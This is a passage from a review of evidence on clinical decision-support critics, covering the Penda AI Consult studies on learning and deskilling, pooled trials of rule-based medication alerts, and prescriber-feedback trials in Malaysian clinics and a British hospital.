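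It is less clear what the officers learned. Korom and colleagues describe the change as a gain in skill, and it also appeared in first checks of treatment, where it was 10 to 15 percentage points. But officers could get fewer red alerts either by practising better medicine or by learning to write notes that the software would not flag. The 10% of officers who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest.

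Obong'o and colleagues interviewed and held focus groups with 42 Penda staff, 26 of them clinical officers, about the button version for *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*. Staff described the tool as a learning aid as well as a help with care, and their confidence in it grew over time. Its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Staff used it differently depending on how complex a case seemed, and the researchers warn that overconfident clinicians will not ask for advice. Self-reported learning is weak evidence, however, because satisfied users may overestimate how much a tool has taught them.

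Clinicians may instead come to rely on the critic and lose skills. AHRQ calls this deskilling and gives the example of a radiologist who gradually becomes less able to read images without software. Agweyu and colleagues raise the same concern and cite an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI. A critic should pose less of this risk than software that supplies the answer, because the clinician still has to make a diagnosis before receiving any comment. The risk would grow if officers began to write careless first plans because they expected the software to catch the mistakes. The falling rate of first-check alerts suggests that this did not happen at Penda during the 11-week study, but that is too short a period to show much about the effects of years of use.

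Neither Penda study properly tested whether officers learn from the tool. That would require switching it off for officers who had used it for some time and comparing their work with that of officers who had never had it. Learning may also have affected the 2026 trial, which began four days after the 2025 study ended and drew on the same network's officers. Some officers in the group without the tool had probably just spent 11 weeks using it, and if they kept what they learned, the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit.

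### Rule-based critics and feedback to prescribers

Older forms of checking have also improved processes, but their benefits for patients are uncertain. Colin and colleagues pooled 12 randomised trials of electronic tools to reduce medication errors, most of them rule-based decision support or alerts. The combined risk of an error was 30% lower with the tools (interval 3% to 49%), but results varied greatly between trials. Without the three most unusual trials, the reduction was 15% (6% to 23%). Even then, they estimated that a new trial could plausibly find a result between a 34% reduction and a 9% increase.

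There is less evidence on actual harm from medicines, and it comes from two of the remaining trials. The risk of harm was 23% lower with the tools, but the interval runs from a 45% reduction to a 10% increase. The reduction in errors is about the same size as AI Consult's reduction in treatment errors, although the trials counted errors in very different ways.

An alternative to interrupting clinicians is to give them feedback afterward. In *The impact of a prescription review and prescriber feedback system*, Lim and colleagues (2018) had pharmacists review 32,220 handwritten prescriptions in 51 government clinics in Malaysia over eight months. During the first four months, some clinics received league tables comparing prescribers' error rates, some received the tables and personal letters grading each prescriber's performance, and some received nothing. In the last four months, every clinic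 received both.

| Clinics | Prescriptions with an error, months 1–4 | Months 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| League tables and letter throughout | 40.7% | 28.4% |
| League tables, then both | 57.9% | 44.8% |
| Nothing, then both | 41.1% | 39.3% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the feedback works, but their figures support this less firmly than they seem to. Some clinics had no feedback during the first four months only, and the average error rate in that period was almost the same with the full programme as without it. The clinics that started late barely improved once they received the same feedback. The feedback may take months to work, since errors fell gradually in the first group. The researchers also randomised only ten health districts, so a few unusual districts could have affected the result.

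Their measure has the same flaw as the Penda ratings. Errors include missing dates, signatures and patients' ages as well as wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, so a prescriber who starts filling in every box will have a lower error rate even without choosing better medicines.

*Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors* (Redwood, Ngwenya and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in a British hospital of feedback on how physicians responded to a rule-based critic. The hospital's prescribing software warned about allergies, excessive doses and drug interactions, and showed alerts for abnormal laboratory results. For four months, half of the 88 junior doctors received a weekly email linking to a personal dashboard that showed how often they had set off serious warnings and ignored laboratory alerts. Penda similarly showed officers their share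 of unresolved red alerts.

The dashboard had no detectable effect on prescribing. Only one of eight comparisons was significant. Among first-year doctors, the share of laboratory alerts ignored fell from 53.6% to 29.2% with the dashboard, and from 47.9% to 47.0% without it. Even this result is hard to interpret, because an alert did not count as ignored if a doctor clicked "accept" and then did nothing about it. In interviews, the junior doctors said the figures did not reflect their own decisions, since they often entered prescriptions that senior colleagues had chosen and the software recorded the resulting warnings under their names.
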